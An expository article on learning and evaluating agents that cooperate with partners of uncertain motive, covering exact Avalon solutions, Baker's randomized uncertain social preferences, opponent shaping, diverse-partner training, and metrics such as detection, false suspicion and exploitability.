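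If fewer than half of the players are traitors, they can replace the mediator with *secure multi-party computation*, a set of cryptographic methods that let a group compute a result together without revealing their private inputs. They use it to compute what a mediator would have told each of them. This is little help to Ana and Ben, because if either is a traitor, half of the players are traitors.

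Seemingly useless information can also change a hidden-role game. Suppose three players receive two cards marked "loyal" and one marked "traitor", then vote for one player, whose team wins. The traitor can claim to be loyal, so the loyal players win at most two-thirds of the time. Now suppose one loyal card is red and the other is blue, and each loyal player announces their card's colour. If the traitor says "red", two players have claimed red, and the one who said "blue" must be loyal. The loyal players can now always win, even though all their messages are public.

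### How hard it is to find the best plan

Computing the value of a hidden-role equilibrium can be easy or very hard, depending on what messages the players can send and whether the traitors act as a single player who sees everything any of them sees. The table covers games with a fixed number of players and a minority of traitors.

| Messages | Traitors act as one | Traitors act separately |
|---|---|---|
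| None | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Public | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| Private | Polynomial time | coNP-hard |

A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem but has no known fast way to find one. A coNP-hard problem is at least as hard as showing that a logical formula has no solution. Even checking a proposed solution to a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem can be as hard as solving an NP-complete problem.

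The polynomial-time result is surprising because more communication usually makes a game larger, but here the mediator allows a simplification. Carminati and colleagues prove that the loyal players can do no better than to report everything they see to the mediator and follow its advice. The traitors can lie, but only with messages a loyal player might have sent, since any other message would expose them. This leaves a two-player game between the mediator and one adversary, which standard methods solve efficiently. If the original game has |H| possible histories and k traitors, the new one has at most |H|ᵏ⁺¹ histories.

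This simplification fails when the traitors act separately, because they then face a team problem of their own. The loyal players can make that problem harder by sending different private messages to different traitors.

Later work confirms that the problem can be hard even without hidden roles. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) proves that finding a team's best policy is Σ₂ᵖ-hard when its members cannot coordinate their random choices, even with a fixed number of players and no chance moves. Approximate Nash equilibria of adversarial team games are much easier to compute but may be poor ones for the team.

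Carminati and colleagues also calculate the *price of hidden roles*, the factor by which secrecy can reduce the loyal team's value. They consider games with a loyal majority that would certainly win if the roles were public. If the most likely assignment of roles has probability p, the price is at most 1/p, because the loyal players can guess that assignment, play as if they were right, and win with probability at least p. With one traitor among five players, they can win at least one time in five, and with two traitors, at least one time in ten. In some games they cannot do better, for example if they win only by naming every traitor.

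### Exact solutions of Avalon

Avalon is a board game in which loyal players try to complete three of five missions. In each round, a leader proposes a group to go on a mission, and the players vote on it. Any traitor in the group can secretly make the mission fail. With five or six players, there are two traitors. Some versions add a loyal player called Merlin, who knows the traitors' identities but must not make this too obvious, because the traitors win if they can identify Merlin at the end. A traitor called Mordred is hidden from Merlin. Percival is a loyal player who sees Merlin and the traitor Morgana but cannot tell which is which.

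The full five-player game has at least 10⁵⁶ situations that a player could have to distinguish. Carminati and colleagues reduced the game to about 10⁸ situations or fewer without changing its value. For example, they showed that the mediator can choose every mission, since the loyal players have enough votes to approve it. The table shows how often the loyal team wins when both sides play optimally and can send private messages.

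| Special roles | Five players | Six players |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| Merlin | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Merlin and Mordred | 41.0% | 52.5% |
| Merlin and two Mordreds | 27.8% | 29.1% |
| Merlin, Mordred, Percival and Morgana | 55.8% | Too large to solve |

Some of these values are easy to check. With five players and no special roles, there are ten possible loyal trios. The two small missions don't matter, and the loyal team needs one success in the three larger ones. It can test three of the ten trios, so its chance of winning is 30 percent. If Merlin knows both traitors, the loyal team always completes its missions. The traitors then have to guess which of the three loyal players is Merlin, and they are wrong two-thirds of the time.

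When both traitors are hidden, Merlin knows nothing. If the role made no difference to the missions, the loyal team would win 30 percent of the time and Merlin would escape in two-thirds of those cases, for a total of 20 percent. The actual value is 27.8 percent, because Merlin's card, like the coloured cards, makes one loyal player different from the others. Suppose only the real Merlin, player A, claims the role. The other two loyal players are then among the remaining four, which leaves six possible trios. The mediator tries ABC, ABD and ABE. The first is right one time in six, and the traitors then have no clue which of the three is Merlin. One of the other two is right one time in three, and the traitors then know that Merlin is A or B, since both went on every mission. The loyal team wins with probability

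1/6 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/18, or 27.8 percent

Most of the other new solutions are harder to follow because they mix many plans with uneven probabilities. The values also assume that players can exchange secret messages and run cryptographic protocols. People at a table usually talk in front of everyone, and so do many of the language models that researchers have had play such games. Carminati and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can compute the value in finite time for games with only public messages.

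## Training agents on random and uncertain reward relations

Carminati and colleagues solved versions of Avalon exactly, but most games are too large for that. Agents instead learn how to treat their partners by playing with them, so what they learn depends on which partners they meet.

### Defectors and pushovers

Bowen Baker of OpenAI proposed a method for training agents that do not know how their partners' rewards depend on their own in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (2020). Baker tested it mainly on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player a reward of 2, mutual defection gives 0, a lone cooperator gets −2 and a lone defector gets 4. The game ends with probability 0.1 after each round, so it lasts ten rounds on average.

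Two selfish agents that start by choosing at random soon learn to defect. Defecting earns 2 more in a round than cooperating, whatever the partner does. Cooperating earns more over the game only if the partner responds to it. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that always cooperates earns 20 on average over the game, and one that always defects earns 4. If more than one partner in nine played tit-for-tat and the rest always defected, playing tit-for-tat would earn more than always defecting. But an untrained partner does not respond to what the other agent does, and both agents learn to defect before either has a reason to reciprocate.

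Language models start out more cooperative, but ordinary reinforcement learning removes this tendency. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several open models in three games of this kind, and all ended up playing greedily. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, got the same result when they trained paired copies of a small model on the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a stag hunt, where nobody gains by betraying a cooperator, 90 percent of their runs still settled on the safe choice.

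Rewarding each agent for the group's total removes the incentive to defect, but partners who care less about others can then exploit the agents, as in the experiments by Albarracin and colleagues. Piche and colleagues found the same problem in Trust-and-Split, a game in which two players exchange messages and then divide coins that are worth ten times as much to one of them. Agents trained on the total averaged 49.9 with each other, but only 17.5 against greedy agents, which averaged 50.6. Two greedy agents averaged 27.5 each, so a cooperator facing a greedy agent would have done better by being greedy too.

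### Random relationships, seen through noise

Baker's method, *randomized uncertain social preferences* (RUSP), changes how much the agents care about one another in every training episode. The rules of the game and the agents' own rewards stay the same. Each episode begins with four steps:

1. The training program divides the agents into groups, choosing with equal probability among the possible sets of group sizes. Three agents can form one group of three, a pair and a single, or three singles.
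2. Within each group, it draws a number between 0 and 1 for how much each agent values its own reward and each other member's. Values between groups are zero.
3. It divides each agent's row of numbers by their sum, so that the row adds up to one. The result is a matrix T, and the agents learn from the linked rewards u = Tr.
4. For every agent k and every entry Tᵢⱼ, it draws a separate uncertainty Σᵢⱼᵏ between 0 and a maximum, σ_max. Agent k sees this uncertainty and a noisy reading of the entry, drawn from a normal distribution with mean Tᵢⱼ and spread Σᵢⱼᵏ.

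Suppose the program pairs Ana with Ben and leaves Carla on her own. It draws 0.6 for Ana's value on her own reward and 0.2 for her value on Ben's, which become 0.75 and 0.25 after division. It draws 0.4 for Ben's value on his own reward and 0.6 for his value on Ana's, which already add up to one. The matrix T is then

| | Ana's reward | Ben's reward | Carla's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana's objective** | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
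| **Ben's objective** | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| **Carla's objective** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Dividing each row by the agent's share in its own reward gives the reward weights. Ana's weight on Ben is 1/3, and his on her is 1.5. If Ana cooperates and Ben defects, their own rewards are −2 and 4, but their linked rewards are −0.5 and 0.4. If both cooperate, each has a linked reward of 2, so Ben prefers to cooperate when Ana does. Ana would rather defect when Ben cooperates, because her linked reward would then be 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 2 = 2.5. In a single round of Baker's game between two agents, an agent prefers to cooperate whatever its partner does if the partner's reward makes up at least a third of its objective.

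None of them sees this matrix. With σ_max = 0.5, and reading Σ as a standard deviation, Ana might see the following, with her uncertainty after each reading:

| Ana's view | Ana's reward | Ben's reward | Carla's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana's objective** | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 0.19 ± 0.10 | −0.12 ± 0.30 |
| **Ben's objective** | 0.05 ± 0.40 | 0.62 ± 0.35 | 0.21 ± 0.25 |
| **Carla's objective** | 0.08 ± 0.15 | −0.03 ± 0.02 | 0.90 ± 0.20 |

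Her reading suggests that Ben puts little weight on her reward, although it makes up 60 percent of his objective. She can see that the reading has an uncertainty of 0.40, so she knows not to rely on it. Ben may have an almost exact reading of that weight, in which case she can learn more from what he does than from her own reading. An agent can also be unsure of its own weights, whereas in Harsanyi's model every player knows its own type.

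The readings in a row need not add up to one, and some are negative even though none of the true entries are. In the reviews NeurIPS published with the paper (2020), one reviewer asked whether this biases the agents, but Baker did not test it.

RUSP gives a learning agent the mix of cooperative and uncooperative partners that selfish self-play lacks. When there are two agents, they are in the same group in half of the episodes, and in three-quarters of those a given agent values its partner enough to cooperate even in a single round. About 37 percent of agents are therefore natural cooperators, and the rest are natural defectors. An agent that cannot tell which kind of partner it has benefits from copying that partner's behaviour.

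For testing, Baker removed all sharing and noise, so that every agent was selfish and could see that the others were too. Cooperation can still survive because no agent sees how certain the others are. A selfish Ana may think that Ben is unsure whether she is selfish and will return her cooperation. Similar doubt sustains cooperation in the model by Kreps and colleagues. Baker supports this idea with experiments rather than a proof, and the NeurIPS meta-review (2020), which supported accepting the paper, urged him to add a theoretical argument.

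### Reciprocity and reputation

In the two-player experiment, each agent saw both players' last moves without error. Baker trained ten sets of agents for each setting and tested them over ten rounds. Selfish agents always defected. RUSP agents learned to cooperate with copies of themselves, and they learned faster when σ_max was higher.

Baker also tested whether RUSP agents would cooperate with anyone, by pairing them with one scripted player that always defected and one that always cooperated. The agents defected more against the defector. Over ten rounds, tit-for-tat would defect nine more times against the defector than against the cooperator. In a related experiment, however, Baker counted an agent as reciprocal even if the difference was only one, so the label covers some agents that a defector could exploit for most of the game.

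People also reward and punish others for how they have treated third parties, which biologists call *indirect reciprocity*. To test for it, Baker had three agents share a game lasting 20 steps on average. At each step, two of them played while the third watched, and each had a random label by which the others could recognise it. He used two tests:

- In *Hold Out*, a trained agent only watches until the last step, when it meets a scripted player for the first time. RUSP agents usually defected against a player they had seen defect and cooperated with one they had seen cooperate. Selfish agents never learned to tell the two apart, and neither did agents trained with random sharing but no uncertainty.
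- In *Prior Rapport*, a trained agent first plays several rounds with a second trained agent, then watches it play against a constant defector, and finally plays both. It should cooperate with its old partner and defect against the defector. In some runs, agents cooperated with the old partner up to 60 percent more than with the defector, but they were far from perfect.

Prior Rapport is the harder test because the old partner may defect against the defector in the middle stage, and the watching agent has to recognise this as fair retaliation. It is also harder to interpret because the agent has its own good experience of the old partner to go on, and one NeurIPS reviewer wondered whether the test measured direct reciprocity instead of reputation. Hold Out is better evidence of reputation because the two players have never met.

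### Forming teams

*Prisoner's Buddy* tests whether agents can form stable pairs. In each round, each of five agents picks another agent or sits out. If two agents pick each other, each gets 2. An agent whose choice is not returned gets −2, and the agent it picked gets 1. The highest possible total is 8, when two pairs form and the fifth agent sits out.

Even then, an agent can gain by breaking a pair. If Alice leaves Bob for Eve while Bob still picks Alice, she gets 2 from the new pair and 1 from Bob's unreturned choice, one more than if she stayed. Selfish agents formed no pairs and earned 0, while RUSP agents formed pairs that usually lasted almost the whole episode. Baker reports that higher uncertainty made the pairs more stable, although a reviewer found this effect less clear than that of random sharing.

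*Oasis* is a physical simulation in which cooperation requires a long series of movements. Three agents each lose 1 point of health per step and share a food source that restores between 2.1 and 2.7 points per step, enough for two agents. They can also attack one another. An agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it survives and −100 when it dies, after which it is out of play for 100 steps. Two agents can keep the food by working together against the third, but each may have an incentive to change sides when its ally is hurt.

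Among selfish agents, deaths were spread fairly evenly. With RUSP and σ_max up to 1, one agent suffered as many as 90 percent of the deaths in an episode, which suggests that the other two had formed an alliance. RUSP agents also earned more and died less often than selfish ones. Pairs that Baker had fixed in advance did better still, so the RUSP agents had not fully learned the game. According to the meta-review of the submitted version, rewards and deaths looked about the same in every condition. The concentration of deaths is stronger evidence for alliances than for general cooperation, since the third agent starves.

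Baker also tried RUSP in Cleanup and Harvest, which resemble the river-cleaning and apple-sharing games that Mohamed and colleagues used. Groups trained with RUSP collected far more apples than selfish groups, and uncertainty about the reward relations made no difference. In those games, agents mainly need a reason to contribute, which the shared rewards supply during training.

### What uncertainty, soft sharing and old opponents contribute

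Baker removed or changed parts of the method one at a time.

| Change to training | Result |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | Less stable reciprocity with two players, and none in Hold Out |
| All agents get identical readings and uncertainties | Constant defection |
| Identical uncertainties but separate readings | Cooperation, often even with a constant defector |
| Nearly equal sharing within groups, no uncertainty | No reciprocity |
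| No older opponents | Much less stable reciprocity |
| Sharing among all agents instead of within groups | Less stable pairs in Prisoner's Buddy |

The noise has to differ between agents. Ana has a reason to respond to Ben's behaviour only if their readings are separate, because with identical readings she cannot learn anything new about their relationship from what he does. Giving each agent a separate uncertainty also means that one often knows much more than the other. The less certain agent then gains most by following the other's lead.

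Nearly equal sharing without noise fails for a similar reason. Agents in a group should always cooperate and agents on their own should always defect, and each agent can see whether it is in a group. Soft sharing adds agents whose reward depends partly on their partners' rewards, but too little to make cooperating worthwhile in a single round. These agents still gain if their partners keep cooperating, so a partner that reciprocates can get them to cooperate. This probably explains why softer sharing produced reciprocity sooner.

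In most experiments, each agent had a 10 percent chance of being replaced by an older version during training. Older versions made mistakes that current ones no longer made, so the agents still got some experience with partners that behaved badly. In Prior Rapport, agents learned to track reputation only if they met many old versions and also had uncertain relationships.

### Where the 2020 results stop

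Baker used no more than five agents in the games of reciprocity and team formation. As groups grow, it becomes harder for an agent to work out which of its actions led to which shared reward. Training also takes a lot of computation. In Oasis, 1,000 training iterations took about 3.8 million episodes, and a run used eight high-end graphics processors and 2,000 ordinary processors for about half a day. Baker compared RUSP only with selfish training, and no independent replication appears to have been published.

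Although the agents were uncertain about their relationships, they could see their partners' moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Strict reciprocity can break down without this information. Suppose two tit-for-tat players learn of each other's moves through reports that, like Ana's, are right 80 percent of the time. Both cooperate in the first round, but each cooperates with probability 68 percent in the third and 54 percent in the sixth. Baker mentions that a mistake could start a lasting exchange of defections, but the experiments do not test whether RUSP agents would forgive such a mistake.

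A more serious limit for Ana is that no weight in the main experiments was negative, so the worst partner an agent could meet in training was indifferent to it. Reciprocity can make cooperation worthwhile even for a partner with some ill will. In Baker's game, a partner that places weight a on a tit-for-tat player's reward gets 20(1 + a) on average by always cooperating and 4 − 2a by always defecting, so it should cooperate if a is at least about −0.73. With a weight of −1, it should defect, because it gets 6 by defecting and 0 by cooperating.

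In a closing remark, Baker reports that he later tried negative weights and that agents then learned to track reputation much more reliably. He also found that agents usually did better when he told them at test time that they were uncertain, even though he gave them accurate readings. Ana is similarly uncertain, since nobody gives her an exact measure of Ben's feelings. Baker gives no figures for either finding.

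### Training with many kinds of partner

RUSP creates variety by changing agents' rewards, while a larger body of research does so by collecting partners that play differently. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) introduced *fictitious co-play*, in which researchers train several self-play agents from different random starting points and save earlier, less skilled versions of each. They then train a new agent to work with the whole collection. This prepares it for unfamiliar conventions and unskilled partners, but all the partners were trained to pursue the same reward.

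In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) describe a failure in the cooking game Overcooked. In one kitchen, every training partner had learned to make onion soup because it took fewer steps. An agent trained with them ignored a partner who was fetching tomatoes and spoiled the soup by adding onions. Their method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives each training partner a hidden reward that puts random positive or negative weights on events such as picking up a tomato. The agent learns to earn the game's ordinary reward alongside partners with varied preferences. Agents trained this way outscored those trained with earlier methods, both with scripted partners and with real people.

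Yu and colleagues prove that some hidden reward can account for any partner whose action depends only on the current state of the game, including a partner that always gets in the way. The result does not cover Ben if he behaves well only until Ana trusts him, unless the state records his past behavior. *CooT* (2025) uses the same model of hidden rewards to train agents that adapt to a partner during play.

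In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues varied the environment as well as the partners. They trained partners in many randomly generated kitchens, then trained a new agent with those partners in many kitchens while it also learned to predict what would happen next. With 73 human players, this agent scored higher than agents from five earlier methods, including fictitious co-play, and the players found it the most adaptable. The network's internal state also contained information about the partner's skill. Every partner shared the agent's reward, so the agent never had to infer whether a partner's goals matched its own.

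*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Baker's idea. Its agents played a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma, half the time against another learning agent and half the time against a scripted player with random rules. The agents were not told which they were facing, and they learned to cooperate with each other. When Weis and colleagues revealed the partner's identity or rules at the start, or removed the scripted players, the agents learned to defect.

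In both projects, then, not knowing the partner led selfish agents to cooperate. Weis and colleagues trace a different path to it:

1. To do well against random scripts, an agent learns to work out its partner's rules during the game and adapt to them.
2. An agent that adapts can be extorted. A new agent trained against it learned to push it into cooperating while keeping more than half of the gains.
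3. When two extortionate agents meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and further training strengthens the effect.

The scripted players follow rules but want nothing, so agents in this experiment have to infer a strategy, not a motive.

### Influencing how a partner learns

*Opponent shaping* is based on this kind of pressure. An agent chooses its actions partly for their effect on what its partner learns. LOLA, the first such method, calculates how the agent's policy will change the partner's next learning step. LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma in 2018, but the method requires knowing how the partner learns, and its computation grows with the square of the number of parameters.

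Later methods avoid this calculation by letting the agent observe a partner over several rounds of learning. Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted the approach to language models. The partner updated after every 20 rounds, while the shaping agent updated only after 100 and received a running count of past outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary learners ended with 1.00 each. A shaping agent got 3.96 and its partner 0.10, less than the partner would have earned from mutual defection. In the stag hunt, the shaping agent raised both players' average from 1.30 to 3.96. Depending on the game, the same technique can help a partner out of a bad equilibrium or exploit that partner.

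*Advantage Alignment* makes shaping cheaper by changing one term in ordinary reinforcement learning. An action's *advantage*, A, is how much better it turns out than the agent's average in the same situation. Agent 1 normally reinforces its action at time t in proportion to its own advantage, A¹ₜ. Advantage Alignment uses

A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ, summed over all earlier times k

Here γ discounts older events and β sets the strength of the new term. The sum measures how well things have recently gone for agent 1, and it acts like a weight on the partner's reward that changes during play. Agent 1 reinforces actions that help the partner when the sum is positive, after a good spell, and actions that hurt the partner when it is negative, after a bad one. According to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), the method also works under partial observability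 and with more than two agents.

Piche and colleagues used it to train a language model on Trust-and-Split. The resulting agents averaged 41.6 with each other. They scored 26.2 against greedy agents, which scored 30.0, so they lost far less than the agents trained on the total. A new selfish agent learned to cooperate when it was trained against a fixed copy of one of these agents. Training also included older versions of the agent as opponents. Without them, scores in a related bargaining game fell from about 111 points to 83, close to the score for greedy play. When Piche and colleagues kept the older versions but removed the shaping term, every run ended in greedy play. As in Baker's experiments, old opponents helped only when something else made reciprocity worthwhile.

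Training requires the partner's advantages, but running the finished agent does not. Two of eight runs still produced greedy agents. Players in Trust-and-Split also have private information, but it is about how much each values the coins in that round, and both want as much as they can get.

RUSP's weakest results were on reputation, where *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) reports much better ones. In its game, agents decide how much to donate to one another and then rate the donor. An agent's action can change its ratings, which change how others treat it much later, and ordinary methods have trouble connecting that treatment to the original action. Lin and colleagues' agent models the others from their public behaviour and uses those models to calculate the effects of its own choices. It reached 99 percent of the reward that full cooperation would give, while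 the usual methods learned to do the same thing in every situation. However, the other agents followed fixed rules for judging one another, and none was secretly trying to ruin anyone's reputation.

### Training with hidden enemies

Uncertainty about motives can also come from a game's payoffs rather than from the other players' attitudes. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (2024) trained agents on a game where they contributed to a common fund without being sure whether their interests were aligned. A combination of reputation, built-in social rewards and fixed agents that steered the group brought learners closer to the best behaviour.

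Fictitious co-play's descendants and most shaping methods have also left out secret enemies. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) is an exception, because it trains agents for hidden-role games. Each agent estimates what the others believe about its role and uses Bayes' rule to predict how its next few actions will change those beliefs. It then favours actions that lead to beliefs under which it expects more reward. Nobody tells it whether to hide or reveal its role, and it may need to do both in a game with allies and enemies.

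In a five-player version of Avalon, agents trained without shaping won 34 percent of the time. The best version of the new method, which estimated each observer's view separately, won 56 percent. Agents that received a direct reward for hiding their role won only 24 percent, so rewarding constant concealment was worse than not rewarding it. In a more complex rescue game, the win rate rose from 10 to 21 percent, but the results varied so much between runs that the gain is uncertain. All the opponents had trained with the agent, and Sane and colleagues leave open whether it would do as well against opponents it had not trained with.

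| Method | What the agent does not know about its partner | Hostile partners in the main tests? |
|---|---|---|
| RUSP | How much it cares about others | No, only selfish ones and a scripted defector |
| Hidden-Utility Self-Play | Its tastes | Not deliberately |
| Zhang and colleagues | Its conventions and skill | No |
| Weis and colleagues | Its strategy | No, although some scripts defect |
| Advantage Alignment in Trust-and-Split | How much it values the coins | No, only greedy ones |
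| Lin and colleagues | Its rules for giving and rating | No |
| Sane and colleagues | Its role | Yes |

Sane and colleagues mainly teach an agent to manage what others believe about it. Ana has the reverse problem of working out what to believe about others. The robust adversarial training of Li and colleagues addresses this more directly, but only for teams whose loyal members share one reward. Baker's matrix could represent any attitude Ben might have if its entries ranged from negative to positive. The agent's training would still need to include noisy observations of its partners' moves and enemies that have learned to wait before acting against it.

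## How to test an agent against partners of unknown motive

Ana's test score depends on which partners she meets, no matter how she learned her policy. In the earlier example, friends always join, enemies always stay, and Ana gets one report of Ben's last action with an accuracy of 0.8. The table repeats her average payoffs from that example and adds a second mix of partners and an agent that knows each partner's type.

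| What Ana does | With a friend | With an enemy | 70% friendly | 90% friendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stays | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Always joins | 4 | 0 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Joins only after a good report | 3.6 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Knows the type | 4 | 2 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

When 90 percent of partners are friendly, following the report no longer beats always joining, because acting on bad reports gains Ana 0.16 points with enemies but loses her 0.36 with friends. Two research groups could therefore test the same two agents with different mixes of partners and reach opposite conclusions. When 80 percent are friendly, both policies average 3.2 points, so the average doesn't show that one of them earns nothing from enemies.

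### What to measure besides the average

Ana can make two kinds of mistake. If f is the share of friends she stays away from (*false suspicion*), d is the share of enemies she stays away from (*detection*) and p is the share of partners who are friendly, her average payoff is

p(4 − 2f) + (1 − p)2d

Anyone who knows f and d can work out her score for any mix of partners, but nobody can work out f or d from her average score for one mix alone. Testing her with equal numbers of friends and enemies is therefore better, even if enemies are rare in practice. In 200 games with 10 percent enemies, only 20 games would measure detection, and an estimate of 80 percent would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. With 100 games against enemies, the margin would be about 8 points. The testers should still tell Ana the realistic share of enemies, because her best policy depends on it.

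| | Always stays | Always joins | Follows the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| False suspicion | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Ana's payoff with an enemy who always stays | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Ana's payoff with an enemy who joined last week | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A friend's own payoff | 0 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Ana's shortfall from knowing the type, 70% friendly | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

An agent's detection rate means little without its rate of false suspicion, because an agent that trusts nobody detects every enemy. When Ana wrongly suspects a friend, she loses 2 points and the friend loses 4, but her score includes only her own loss. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) suggests also measuring what an agent's partners earn, as a sign of how the agent might affect people.

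An agent's actions may not show what it has noticed. When 90 percent of partners are friendly, Ana should join even after a report of Stay, so her actions don't show whether she has learned anything about Ben. But her probability that he is friendly should fall to 0.69 after that report and rise to 0.97 after a report of Join. If she states these probabilities, their average squared error is 0.075, compared with 0.090 if she always says 0.9. With a second report, she can use the information to choose better. If she stays away only after two reports of Stay, she avoids 64 percent of enemies and 4 percent of friends, and her average rises slightly above the 3.6 she gets from always joining.

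*Exploitability* is how much worse the agent does against an adversary that has trained against it. Suppose the payoffs in a second week are k times as large, and Ana joins in the first week and follows the report in the second. Her total is 1.6k against an enemy who always stays, and 4 + 0.4k against one who joins in the first week and waits until the second to stay. An adversary that wants only to lower her reward does better to wait if k is above 3.33. With k = 5, waiting lowers her total from 8 to 6. A test with equal stakes would miss this weakness, because the adversary would have no reason to wait.

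An agent can fall short of the score it would get by knowing its partner's type because the report is noisy and because it makes poor choices. Li and colleagues also made this comparison with knowing the type. When 70 percent of partners are friendly, an agent that sees only the report can average at most 3.0, so noise accounts for 0.4 of the shortfall. An agent that always joins loses another 0.2 through its own choices. When 90 percent are friendly, noise accounts for 0.2, and an agent that follows the report loses another 0.2.

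### Partners the agent has never met

These measurements should come from *held-out partners*, which the agent did not train with. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork, uses three separate sets of partners. An agent trains with the first set, researchers choose its training settings using the second, and only the third is used to score it. Without the second set, researchers could tune an agent to the partners they later test it on.

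The library's own comparison tried up to 140 settings for each method and task, and no method was best on every task. Methods that explicitly model teammates helped in Overcooked, where partners take on different roles. They made little difference in foraging and did clearly worse than a standard learning method in a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi. All the partners shared the agent's reward.

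Held-out partners may still resemble the training partners, especially if the same algorithm produced both. *ConventionPlay* (2026) therefore builds its test partners independently of any training population. Some are hand-coded, such as a stubborn tit-for-tat player that copies its partner only when the partner's action is in a limited set. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tests new partners separately from new layouts. This helps show which of the two an agent cannot handle. In a test of unknown motives, some held-out enemies should also hide their aims in ways the training enemies did not.

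Scores with different partners are hard to compare, because a low score may reflect a weak partner. *ROTATE* (2025) and *JaxAHT* therefore divide the agent's score with each partner by the score of the *best response*, the policy that scores highest with that partner. Dividing in this way can change the ranking when some partners are hostile. With 85 percent friendly partners, always joining earns Ana more than following the report (3.4 against 3.3), but following the report has the higher normalised score (0.885 against 0.85). The ranking changes because a loss of 2 points is half of what she could earn with a friend but all of what she could earn with an enemy.

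The best response found by training is also only an estimate. In *JaxAHT*, agents trained with many partners sometimes outscored policies trained specifically for one of them. Agapiou and colleagues trained agents directly on each test scenario for a billion steps to estimate the highest possible score, but in more than a dozen scenarios the first attempt did no better than random. An adversary's training can fail in the same way, so an unsuccessful attack is only weak evidence that an agent is safe.

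### Changing one condition at a time

To find out why an agent fails, researchers can vary three conditions separately: how well it sees, whether it knows its partner's type, and whether its objective includes its partner's reward. With two settings for each, a *factorial design* tests all eight combinations. The table shows Ana's own reward in Join or Stay when 70 percent of partners are friendly and she makes the best choice for her objective.

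| Report on Ben's last action | Ana knows his type | Selfish Ana | Ana with a weight of 0.5 on Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Yes | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Always right | No | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Right 80% of the time | Yes | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Right 80% of the time | No | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Ana loses nothing if only one condition changes from the easiest case. A noisy report does no harm if she knows Ben's type, and she can infer his type from a perfect report. If the report is noisy and she doesn't know his type, she loses 0.4, or 0.6 if she also cares about him. In that hardest case, a perfect report or knowledge of his type would each recover the full 0.6, and removing her concern for him would recover 0.2. Testing each condition separately would miss these interactions.

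The lower score of 2.8 results from the weight of 0.5, not from a mistake. At that weight, joining is worthwhile for Ana if there is at least a one-third chance that Ben will join. After a report of Stay, the chance is still 37 percent, so she joins. On average, this lowers her own reward by 0.2 and raises Ben's by 0.56, so testers should record both her own reward and her linked reward.

A further comparison would separate the effect of noise from the effect of concealment. If every enemy joined last week to earn a good report, a selfish Ana who doesn't know Ben's type averages 2.8 whether the report is perfect or noisy, while one who knows his type still averages 3.4. A better sensor would therefore help her only against enemies who don't hide their motives this way.

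A test of how an agent's view affects its performance should keep the partners the same. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) compared agents trained with full and partial views, testing both with the same held-out partners, all of which had partial views. Their rewards differed by only 7.2 points, which was not significant. However, the agents with full views had trained with partners that also had full views, and were then tested with partners that might search or wait when unsure, so the comparison may understate the value of seeing more. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly compared attacks on teams under full and partial observability, and in a foraging game the attacks did serious damage under both.

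Limiting what an agent sees doesn't always make a task harder. With 90 percent friendly partners, Ana's best policy ignores a single report, so lowering the report's accuracy from 0.8 to 0.6 would not change her score. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) checked for this problem in 37 widely used cooperative scenarios. They trained agents with and without memory, ten times each, and counted memory as useful if it reliably raised the reward and the agents' actions depended on their histories. Memory met both conditions in 16 scenarios (43 percent).

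They also measured whether one agent's private information helped predict another's action, beyond what the other's own history revealed. It did in one of five layouts in the original Overcooked, where agents see everything, and in nine of eleven in a newer version that hides information. Memory did not improve rewards in any layout of either version, so an agent may need to know what its partner sees without needing a long memory. These results describe the policies that two standard algorithms learned, so they don't show, for example, that memory is useless in Hanabi, where the algorithms failed to make good use of it.

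Designers can also write tasks that require agents to share information. In one task in *MASBench* (2026), a set of tests for teams of language models, two agents each hold part of the evidence for a question, and neither can answer it alone.

### POSGGym and the cost of a wrong partner model

*POSGGym* (Schwartz, Newbury and colleagues, 2025) provides 14 partially observable games, most with ready-made partners. In nearly all the games, researchers can change settings such as how far an agent sees. They can also give an agent a model of the game that differs from the real one, to test what happens when its assumptions are wrong.

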